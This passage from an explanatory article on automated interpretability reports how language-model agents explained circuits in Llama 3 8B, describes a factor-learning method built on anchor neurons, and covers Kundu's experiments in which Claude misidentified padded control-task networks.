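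The researchers then gave HYVE ten components from the All-for-One circuit, which Llama 3 8B uses to add three numbers. They established each component's role themselves through interventions, and three people judged the agent's descriptions.

| Language model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

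Claude and GPT-5.4 mostly identified the attention heads that carry the numbers to the last token. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the planted circuits. But here it often assumed that a component mattered because researchers could decode the answer from it, a mistake that researchers using probes have also made. This is only one circuit, but it shows that a good score on planted networks may not carry over to a language model.

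Language models may also have been trained on text about a circuit before they are asked to explain it. Khan and colleagues cite *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* by Haklay and colleagues (2026), which found that agents can recall published explanations, so agreement with experts does not prove that an agent discovered anything. Khan and colleagues therefore left out the task with names ("John gave a book to"), whose circuit is famous. The All-for-One paper appeared after the stated end of the closed models' training data, which makes recall less likely there, but future models will probably be trained on it.

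In all these tests, people or other methods had already chosen the task and found the circuit. HYVE explains the parts it receives, so it can't show that someone has chosen the wrong parts. The agents also used older models than Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and newer models may write better code and tests.

### Learning the variables from measurements

Saulus and colleagues try to find the algorithm without a human or machine proposing a candidate. Their method records a network's activations, first normally and then while some neurons are held at fixed values. From these recordings, it learns a small set of *factors* that explain how neurons influence one another. Each factor summarises some neurons and passes that summary to others. The factors serve as the variables of the high-level algorithm.

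If all influence between neurons passes through such factors, the model made only of factors is provably a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that the two respond in the same way to interventions.

But can a researcher find the right factors from data? Suppose early neurons 1, 2 and 3 influence later neurons 4, 5 and 6 only through two factors, P and Q:

| Early neuron | Factors it feeds | Later neurons it influences |
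|---|---|---|
| 1 | P | 4, 5 |
| 2 | P and Q | 4, 5, 6 |
| 3 | Q | 5, 6 |

The researcher can measure the last column but not the middle one. Neuron 1 feeds only P, so the neurons it influences are exactly those that P influences. Neuron 3 reveals Q in the same way. Neuron 2 influences everything that either factor influences, so it isn't evidence of a third factor. If neurons 1 and 3 also fed both factors, all three rows would read 4, 5, 6, and there would appear to be only one factor.

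Neurons 1 and 3 are called *anchors*. Saulus and colleagues prove that if every factor has at least one anchor among the neurons that feed it and at least one among the neurons it influences, the links between neurons and factors are unique, apart from the order of the factors. Recovering the network's connections from data requires further assumptions, including that no unmeasured cause affects several neurons at once.

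Knowing the links does not determine the factors' values, because any reversible recoding of a factor works equally well unless researchers assume more. If they assume that each factor is a weighted sum of the neurons that feed it, for example, its values are fixed except for scale and offset.

The anchor assumption is weaker than requiring each neuron to belong to only one variable, but it could still fail. In the earlier example, two hidden neurons each held a mixture of both inputs, so neither could serve as an anchor. Saulus and colleagues consider it plausible that large networks contain some neurons that contribute to a single concept, but they do not prove it.

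The researchers tested the method on artificial systems with 16 to 128 variables and three to eight factors, built to satisfy the assumptions. Where the factors should in theory be recoverable up to scale, the average correlation between learned and true factors was 0.83. In the experiments reported in detail, scores for individual settings ranged from 0.73 to 0.93, compared with 0.58 to 0.70 after the researchers randomly mixed the learned or the true factors. The method therefore finds more than an arbitrary mixture, but its results vary considerably.

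The real networks they tested were five small ones that decide whether a number is divisible by 6. Each has 96 hidden neurons, while GPT-2 small has 384 times as many. The researchers also had to choose which concepts to compare with the learned factors, and they picked divisibility by 2 and by 3 and the sum of the digits, with unrelated properties such as divisibility by 7 as controls. The method removes the need to write down an algorithm first, but someone still has to recognise what a factor represents. For a network that predicts protein structures, that may be as hard as proposing the algorithm.

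### When the right explanation is not on the list

In one of Kundu's experiments, a language model had useful evidence but lacked the right idea. Kundu trained networks on four simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole, and added unused inputs and extra outputs so that network size would not reveal the task. The language model's prompt did not mention this padding.

The first version had eight inputs and four outputs, the same as LunarLander, one of the four tasks. Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. In the pole-balancing network, the padding made outputs behave in pairs. Claude noticed this every time but mistook the pairs for the lander's side engines. Kundu had written the grading rules in advance, but following them could not reveal this design mistake.

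The second version had ten inputs and five outputs, which matched another public benchmark. Claude wrongly named that benchmark in 21 of 28 attempts. Only the other seven responses mentioned padding or unused inputs, and all seven identified the task correctly. In one of them, Claude reasoned that training never changes the weights of an unused input, so those weights should keep their initial pattern. It counted six inputs whose weights had changed and concluded that the task was Acrobot.

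The weights therefore contained enough evidence, and Claude could use that evidence once it considered padding. In these experiments, automation mostly replaced the researcher's expectations with the model's. The model's expectations may sometimes be better, since they draw on many more datasets and methods than one person knows. But they can be the same in every run, as with the 15 answers of "English", so repeating the question may not reveal the error. The teams that studied the permutation network could correct one another partly because they started from different ideas.

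Kundu could have told Claude that some inputs might be unused, but notes that this would have given away part of the solution.
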